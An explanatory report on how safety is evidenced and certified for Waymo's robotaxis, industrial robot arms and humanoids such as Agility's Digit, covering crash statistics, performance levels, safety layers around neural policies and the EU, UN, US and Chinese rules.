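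Waymo's cars haven't yet driven far enough to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate used in RAND's calculation, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance. The distance is also just short of the 275 million miles that RAND calculated would be needed even if there were no deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to report fatal crashes separately. Its figure for serious injuries, which includes deaths, is encouraging, but the share of serious crashes that are fatal could differ between driverless and human-driven cars.

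Quartz (2026) reports analysts' criticism that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Restricting the human figures to similar roads makes the comparison fairer, but the result still applies only to those roads. The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has had some of its recent trouble, and covers cities that get little snow. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) adds that the expansion to 15 American cities keeps exposing the cars to situations for which they have no scripted response.

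Crash counts also leave out some kinds of harm. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. In response to concerns about cars stopping unexpectedly, Waymo says its figures include any resulting crash that involves one of its cars. That doesn't address the disrupted emergency responses, because a robotaxi can delay an ambulance without crashing. Waymo's internal criteria cover stranded cars, so it could publish those results too.

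Another objection is that a car with no driver, and often no passengers, has fewer people in it to injure. Waymo points out that its figures include injuries to anyone involved in a crash, and that airbags deploy even in an empty car. This reply is convincing because airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes did.

Waymo's record combines many versions of its software, and the company has a weaker answer to this problem. It says that dividing the miles among versions would leave too few for reliable statistics. At least a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, so old software doesn't dominate the total, but the combined record doesn't show that the latest release is as safe as the average. Waymo has to rely on its pre-release tests to show that.

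### What authorities require

None of the main authorities asks for a mathematical proof that the driving software is safe. They differ in how much they trust the manufacturer's own tests.

| Authority | Tests | Audits | Who decides before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation | Virtual, track and road | Safety management and safety case | A national approval authority |
| European Union | Virtual, track and road | Safety management, documents and simulators | A national approval authority |
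| US federal government | None specific to driving software | None routinely | The manufacturer, by its own declaration |
| California | The company's own, under permits | Review of the application | State agencies, relying partly on the company's declaration |
| China | Product and road tests | Safety assessment | National or local government |

The newest rules are the UN's, which governments adopted on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Countries have six months after formal notification to object, so the regulation was not yet in force in early December. A parallel text covers countries outside the regulation's approval system, including the United States and China, and takes effect only where a country writes it into its own law.

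Under the UN rules, the vehicle must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The draft relied on a safety case rather than a single performance threshold, according to the law firm Sidley in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system, show that their virtual test tools are credible (UN News, 2026), and keep monitoring the vehicles after release. The rules therefore depend heavily on how well each country's auditors understand the evidence. Waymo's attentive-driver model is one way to measure whether driving is "competent and careful", but a different model could give a different pass mark.

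The EU has had its own rules, Regulation 2022/1426, since 2022. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) explains that they too take human driving as the baseline. The regulation suggests one death per ten million hours as a possible target. By the rule of three, confirming that would take 30 million hours without a death, and Waymo's entire record is about 11 million hours, assuming an average of 25 mph. A manufacturer therefore can't confirm that it meets such a target with road tests alone before release.

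This is why the EU also examines the simulator. The manufacturer must document what the simulator can represent, how accurate it is, whether its code and data are correct, whether staff can use it properly, and whether it suits its purpose. The manufacturer must also compare simulated results with physical tests, and the authority can ask for more physical tests. A simulator can be credible for emergency braking on a dry road but unacceptable for heavy rain.

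In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. These cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection, but not how well the software drives. Waymo adds its driving system to cars that their makers have already certified. The government acts mainly after the cars are on the road, through mandatory crash reports, investigations and recalls. Waymo's safety comparison depends on those crash reports, which outside researchers can also use.

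California requires companies to get permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues separate ones for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public deployment. The department also approves the domain in which the vehicles may operate. According to a Waymo filing, the department approved a larger domain on 21 November 2025, and the company then applied to the state's utilities commission, which regulates passenger service. For deployment, the company has had to certify that it has tested the vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe. The state can withdraw permission, as it did for freeways in November 2026.

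China combines national approval with local permits. Under a national pilot programme announced in 2023, manufacturers submit vehicles for tests and a safety assessment before the industry ministry approves them for a limited set of roads. The first approvals, in December 2025, were for cars whose drivers must be ready to take over. Driverless taxi services have grown mainly under city permits, which typically let companies remove the safety driver in stages.

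### What other robots can borrow

Most of this method would also work for a warehouse or household robot. Its developer could define an operating domain, set targets before testing, replay altered recordings, repeat a sample of simulated tests on hardware, and limit the hours each new release can run. The safety case would look much the same, as would the arithmetic for comparing a small number of injuries with the number expected.

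A robot company would have much less evidence than Waymo. With 100 robots working 16 hours a day, it would need about 19 years to match the roughly 11 million hours that Waymo's cars have driven.

Driving is also a more stable task than housework. A city's streets and traffic rules change slowly, so a vehicle's record this year is good evidence of how it will perform next year. If a household robot learns to cook after a year of folding laundry, its operating domain expands to include knives and hot oil, and its laundry record is little evidence of how safely it will handle them.

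Few tasks have as good a human benchmark as driving. Police record crashes and governments estimate how far people drive, so researchers can calculate a human crash rate for a particular part of a city. Nobody keeps comparable records of how many injuries people cause per hour of unloading dishwashers or carrying boxes near children. Workplace injury statistics help in some industries, but they rarely give the hours spent on each task. A robot maker would have to collect the human data itself or set an acceptable injury rate without it.

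## How factory, legged and humanoid robots are certified

Factory robots have had safety rules for decades. The rules cover the parts that stop the robot, slow it down or keep it away from people, rather than how well it does its task. For an arm fixed to the floor, a certificate therefore normally covers these safety functions and not the policy that moves the arm, so the policy can be a neural network with no proven guarantees. This approach is harder to apply when the robot has to balance, or when a neural network is used to detect people.

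The accident record helps to explain why the rules took this form. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts the death of Robert Williams, a worker killed by a parts-picking robot at a Ford plant in Michigan in January 1979. A jury later awarded his family $10 million. Larry Layne of the workplace-safety institute NIOSH counted 41 robot-related workplace deaths in the United States from 1992 to 2017. Most involved stationary robots, and many of the victims were doing maintenance. A more accurate control policy would probably have saved few of them, because an arm that does its job perfectly can still hit someone standing in its path.

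### Performance levels

A company that installs a robot begins with a risk assessment, which lists the ways the machine could hurt someone. The company then removes the hazards it can by design, for example by rounding a sharp gripper, and puts guards or protective devices around the rest. If a protective device relies on a control system, the standard ISO 13849 sets how reliable that system has to be, called its performance level. The required level depends on how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way.

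| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Fewer than one in | Example of a hazard that requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours | Slight injury, rare exposure, avoidable |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours | Slight injury, frequent exposure, avoidable |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 hours | Serious injury, rare exposure, avoidable |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours | Serious injury, frequent exposure, avoidable |
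| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours | Serious injury, frequent exposure, hard to avoid |

A dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to act, such as a relay welding shut so that it can no longer cut the power. Such a failure injures someone only if they also walk into the robot's path.

Confirming level d by testing would take at least three million hours without a failure, by the rule of three, so engineers instead calculate the failure rate from component data. Suppose either of two channels can stop the arm, each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and a self-test checks both every eight hours. Independent failures would disable both channels between the same two tests about once in 1.25 billion hours. But if 2% of failures disable both channels at once, for instance because the cabinet overheats, the stop function fails about once in five million hours. That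 rate is still within level d, and nearly all of it comes from shared failures.

The calculation works because relays and chips fail at known rates. Software doesn't wear out, so for safety software ISO 13849 relies on careful development, with a written specification, reviews and tests. A trained neural network has no code that a reviewer could compare line by line with a specification, which makes it very hard for a learned policy to obtain its own performance level.

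### What ISO 10218 asks for

ISO 10218 is the main standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, workpieces and fence. According to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots*, thoroughly revised versions of both parts replaced the 2011 editions in February 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) does not cover uses that involve the general public, such as service robots and consumer products.

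The 2011 edition made level d the default for a robot's safety functions. The new edition sets requirements for each function separately. It also brings the rules for people and robots working together into the main text, as *Introduction to Robot Safety Standards* notes.

The robot must have an emergency stop, which a person triggers, and a protective stop, which a device such as a gate switch triggers. Of the three categories of stop, category 0 cuts the power at once, category 1 brakes under power and then cuts it, and category 2 brakes and leaves the power on. While someone is inside the fence teaching the robot a movement, the robot must move no faster than 250 mm/s.

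A fence with interlocked gates is the oldest way to keep people and robots apart. A cell without a fence can instead monitor the distance to the nearest person and stop the robot before it reaches them. Some light robot arms may touch people if the contact force and pressure stay below limits set for each part of the body. These requirements do not depend on how the robot's program chooses its movements.

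For an open cell, the minimum distance at which the robot must begin to stop is roughly

S = v_h·(t_r + t_s) + v_r·t_r + d_s + C

A person approaches at speed v_h, which the standards assume to be a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. The system takes time t_r to react, and the arm takes time t_s to stop. The arm moves at speed v_r until it begins to brake, then covers distance d_s while braking. C is the distance added because a hand can reach past the point where the sensor detects the body.

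### A neural policy in a certified cell

Suppose a neural policy directs an arm that picks metal parts from a bin. The front of the cell is open, with a laser scanner near the floor. The policy sends commands to the arm's ordinary controller. A separate safety controller, certified to level d, reads the joint sensors and the scanner. It stops the arm if the arm exceeds 1 m/s, leaves a box-shaped workspace, or moves while a person is closer than S.

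If the reaction time is 0.1 s, the stopping time is 0.4 s and C is 1.1 m, the person covers 0.8 m and the arm 0.3 m, so S is 2.2 m. If the owner limits the arm to 0.25 m/s and this cuts its stopping time to 0.1 s, S falls to about 1.5 m.

Suppose the policy mistakes a reflection for a part and swings the arm towards the aisle. The safety controller stops the arm when it passes 1 m/s or reaches the edge of the workspace, which the engineer has set back from the aisle by the arm's stopping distance. This works without any information about the reflection, and the owner can retrain the policy every week without changing the certified safety controller.

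Policies make many such mistakes. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. In this cell the mistakes waste parts and time, but they hurt someone only if the safety function has also failed. At the upper limit for level d, a thousand such cells running nonstop would have about nine dangerous failures of the safety function a year, each of which would leave the next person to enter the cell unprotected.

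The limits don't cover everything the policy might do. The arm could stay inside its box and below its speed limit and still let go of a part that flies into the aisle. It could also pick up something the risk assessment didn't cover. If the assessment covered only smooth castings and someone tells the policy to sort knife blades, the company would have to assess the risk again, because Part 2 of ISO 10218 treats the workpiece as part of the application. This constrains general-purpose policies, whose main attraction is that people can give them new tasks without an engineer.

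### Stopping a robot that has to balance

A category 0 stop, which cuts power to the motors immediately, leaves a fixed arm safely held by its brakes but makes a two-legged robot fall over. Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit is about 1.75 m tall and weighs about 65 kg. A rigid body of that height that starts 5 degrees off vertical hits the floor in a little over a second, with its top moving at about 7 m/s. A person walking towards it covers about 2 m in that time, and the falling body can reach 1.75 m from its base. The stop would therefore have to begin when the person was almost 4 m away for the robot to finish falling before the person came within reach.

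Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because the robot fell if communication with the controller failed. Agility later moved the safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, this keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over.

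The onboard controller provides safety functions at level d, according to Business Wire. That rating can cover deciding to stop and finally cutting power, but between the two, the robot stays up only if its balance controller works. On a humanoid, that controller may well be learned. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes how Agility used NVIDIA's simulation tools to develop Digit's whole-body controller. If the same network also lowers the robot to the floor, the learned policy becomes part of the safety function, which the cell with the fixed arm avoids.

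Testing such a stop to level d would take a long time. Suppose a robot works 16 hours a day and stops for people ten times a day, and every fall during a stop counts as a dangerous failure. To stay below one dangerous failure in a million hours, the robot must fall in fewer than one in 625,000 stops. By the rule of three, confirming this would take about 1.9 million stops without a fall, which 100 robots would need about five years to complete. The estimate assumes that the software doesn't change during the test.

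Hardware can make the problem smaller. A humanoid upper body on a broad wheeled base stays upright without power, and a robot that moves slowly with its knees bent doesn't have as far to fall. Another option, like the backup controller in run-time assurance, is a separate, simpler controller that only makes the robot sit down. Its developers would still have to show that it works from every posture in which the robot might need to stop.

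### The missing standard

No published standard yet covers legged and humanoid robots in industrial settings. According to the British standards body BSI, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, should fill the gap. It applies to robots with legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". ISO lists it as a committee draft at the consultation stage; a public draft and a final vote normally follow. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication around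 mid-2028. A second part, on integrating the robots into a workplace, will follow. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't apply to a robot in a shop or a home.

China is working on a much broader set of rules. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft plan to write at least 100 standards by 2028, covering everything from capability tests to safety governance. The same government wants the capacity to deploy 10,000 humanoids by the end of 2026, which means many robots will be at work before the standards exist. *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* points out that until then, users have to bear the risk of injury and damage when a humanoid falls.

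Daniele Pucci, who runs the Italian humanoid maker Generative Bionics, says that a machine that is "clever on average" isn't the same as one that is "safe in the worst case". According to *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (Robotics & Automation News, December 2026), the company combines AI with independent safety-critical control systems and covers the robot in a skin that senses touch, force and nearby objects. This design applies the safety-layer position to a humanoid. But an independent system that could only cut the power would have the same problem as Agility's external controller, so it must also be able to bring the robot down gently. The company plans its first tests in a working shipyard for early 2027 and a commercial launch between 2028 and 2030, so there is no operating record yet.

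Agility has kept every Digit at customers' sites behind physical barriers. Its goal for the next model is "cooperative safety", which means that the robot and people share a space at a safe distance without a barrier. Melonie Wise, then at Agility, said in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that there were "zero" cooperatively safe humanoids.

In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed to work safely alongside people. It watches for people and moves aside, stops or sits down, depending on what it detects. The company's chief business officer argued in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls. Koetsier's *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (2026) reports that the robot will ship in 2027 and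 that FORT Robotics supplies a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot immediately.

### Neural networks inside safety functions

Digit 5 has to recognise people to keep its distance, and a neural network normally does this. A laser scanner like the one in the factory cell reacts to any object in its field without recognising it. Manufacturers can certify the scanner because the measurement is simple, but a robot that relies on one also stops for boxes and pillars. A neural network that processes camera images can tell a person from a pillar, but if it misses the person, the safety function has failed. For a robot that meets people 20 times an hour, performance level d would allow at most one missed person in 20 million encounters.

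ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect safety. The first category is AI that makes decisions within a safety function, such as Digit 5's detection of people. The second is AI used to develop safety functions. The third is AI outside the function that can still affect it indirectly, and the fourth is AI that engineers have isolated from it completely. The policy in the factory cell would be in the third or fourth category. The report gives guidance but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, should be more binding, but NVIDIA, which leads the work on it, still describes it as upcoming. Agility wants the new document to require measured performance, detection of the AI's own failures, and monitoring after deployment.

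NVIDIA also sells Halos, a platform for this kind of safety function. In one version, cameras on the walls track people and robots, and a separate monitor checks for blocked lenses, poor light and images unlike those in training. A small, rule-based program on an isolated part of the chip then determines whether the robot must slow down or stop.

A system like this is easier to accept when it only adds stops, because the robot's own sensors still work as before if the cameras miss someone. In NVIDIA's main example, however, the cameras switch off an autonomous forklift's onboard protection when they detect nobody in the loading area. They do this because the forklift otherwise tends to crawl inside a trailer, where its sensors mistake the walls for obstacles. If the cameras miss a worker in the loading area, the forklift lacks the protection it would have had without the AI. TÜV Rheinland,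 a German testing company, has inspected the concept, which is an earlier and weaker step than certifying a finished forklift.

Outside inspection of humanoids has also begun. NVIDIA runs an accredited inspection lab that checks whether customers have built its safety components into their robots correctly. The customer then takes the report to a certification company such as TÜV or UL Solutions. Agility is having Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity inspected there before final certification, and Boston Dynamics is a member of the lab. The lab may be competent, but NVIDIA sells the platform, inspects its use and helps write the standards, so independent assurance comes mostly from the final certification, which is done by a company with no stake in the platform.

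### The European rules from January 2027

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which applies from 20 January 2027, writes the distinction between the policy and its safety functions into law. It defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A policy that only picks parts doesn't meet that definition, because dropping a part doesn't disable a protective measure. A network that detects people does meet it, and a network that keeps a humanoid upright while it stops most likely does too.

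Makers of most machines may assess their own products, but a European Parliament summary lists six categories that need an independent assessor. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Another is machines with such systems built in, though the independent assessment then covers only those systems.

The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, thinks the term covers any trained network, even one that stops learning before the sale, because its behaviour evolved during training. Someone could equally argue that a frozen network no longer evolves. The dispute may matter less for devices that detect people, because they are also on a second list. Their makers can avoid an outside assessor only by following harmonised standards, which don't yet exist for AI under this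 regulation.

One requirement does apply to the policy itself. A control system with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". For the movement space, this is close to a legal duty to install a safety layer. The defined task is harder to enforce, because no simple monitor can check whether a robot is still doing its task when, for example, it puts utensils in the oven.

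Developers who retrain often benefit from the rules for later changes. An update counts as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer didn't foresee it and it creates or increases a risk that calls for new protective measures. A planned update to the policy within unchanged limits would not count.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery out of the group of products to which the full high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act would have applied. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. So for up to a year and a half, some learned safety components will need an outside assessor before the detailed AI requirements exist. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards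 in the meantime, and that the general safety requirements still apply. According to the law firm Steptoe in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amended Act also separates safety components from AI that serves only purposes such as automation or performance. An ordinary learned policy therefore again seems to fall outside the strictest rules.

No US agency approves factory robots in advance. After something has gone wrong, the workplace regulator OSHA applies a general rule on guarding machines and employers' general duty to keep workplaces safe. It treats ISO 10218 and its American counterpart as accepted practice.

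### What makers say they test

Certificates rarely cover the learned policy, so its quality depends on what the maker tests before shipping. Makers describe their methods more readily than their results.

| Company | Published | Asserted or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics | Simulated regression tests; test robots that together walk over 2,000 hours a week | Fewer falls than before, without a rate |
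| ANYbotics | Certified explosion protection for one model | The certificate doesn't cover the gait |
| Agility | Over 65,000 hours at nine customer sites | An on-site audit of mechanical, shock and interaction hazards |
| Figure | One network run unchanged on ten robots; 1,250 hours at a BMW plant | Robustness to trips and shoves, without a pass mark |

The ANYbotics certificate for the ANYmal X, a four-legged inspection robot, covers only the risk of the robot igniting gas at a refinery or chemical plant. Inspectors can assess this serious hazard by checking the casing and electronics. The certificate does not depend on whether the robot can walk without falling.

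Agility's 65,000 hours are the largest figure from a humanoid at work. Even if Digit had injured nobody in that time, the rule of three would only rule out injury rates above one in about 22,000 hours, and the boundary of level d is 46 times lower. The robots also worked behind barriers, so the hours are almost no evidence of how they would behave next to people. They are better evidence of how often Digit drops a bin or falls, but Claims Journal doesn't give those counts. The audit appears in Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype*, a marketing page that calls the fleet "certified".

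In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company, alleging that it had dismissed him for warning that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The allegations concern the robots' force and the company's safety programme, and a successful demonstration would not reveal problems with either.

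Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, similarly argues that demonstrations take place in good conditions and don't show how a robot copes with rare, messy ones. There is also no body of injury statistics to rely on, because humanoids have spent too little time among workers and fences prevent the injuries that would show how dangerous a robot is.

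### Safety layer or separation

Supporters of safety layers can cite the fixed arm as their best example. Its certified cell works like run-time assurance for aircraft, except that it stops the arm instead of performing a recovery manoeuvre.

However, a certified cell's guarantee is of a different kind, because it relies on a calculated failure rate and an assumed walking speed. Someone who runs in at 4 m/s can reach the arm before it stops. The practice supports putting the effort into a small component, but it doesn't show that a mathematical proof, such as one based on a barrier function, makes that component trustworthy.

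Sceptics read the same record as evidence that fences work and that the safety layer has yet to be tested. The evidence on humanoids supports them. Agility, the company with the most to gain from removing the barriers, concluded that its onboard safety controller and category 1 stop were not enough to protect people nearby. Koetsier also reports an argument from Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit that when a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something has already gone wrong in its decisions. Cass has a commercial interest in better training data, but his objection is a strong one for a machine that can't always avoid harm by stopping.

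Separation isn't always essential. Light arms that limit contact force have worked beside people without fences for years, and their certificates don't depend on the policy either. They don't need fences because they are harmless when they stop and a joint sensor can detect a collision without recognising what the arm has hit. The safety layer works wherever stopping is safe and detection is simple.

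No humanoid meets either condition yet. Digit 5 could meet both if an independent body certifies its detection of people and the way it sits down, and if it then works among people for a long time without hurting anyone. A certificate for the safety controller alone would not show whether the robot stays on its feet when told to stop.
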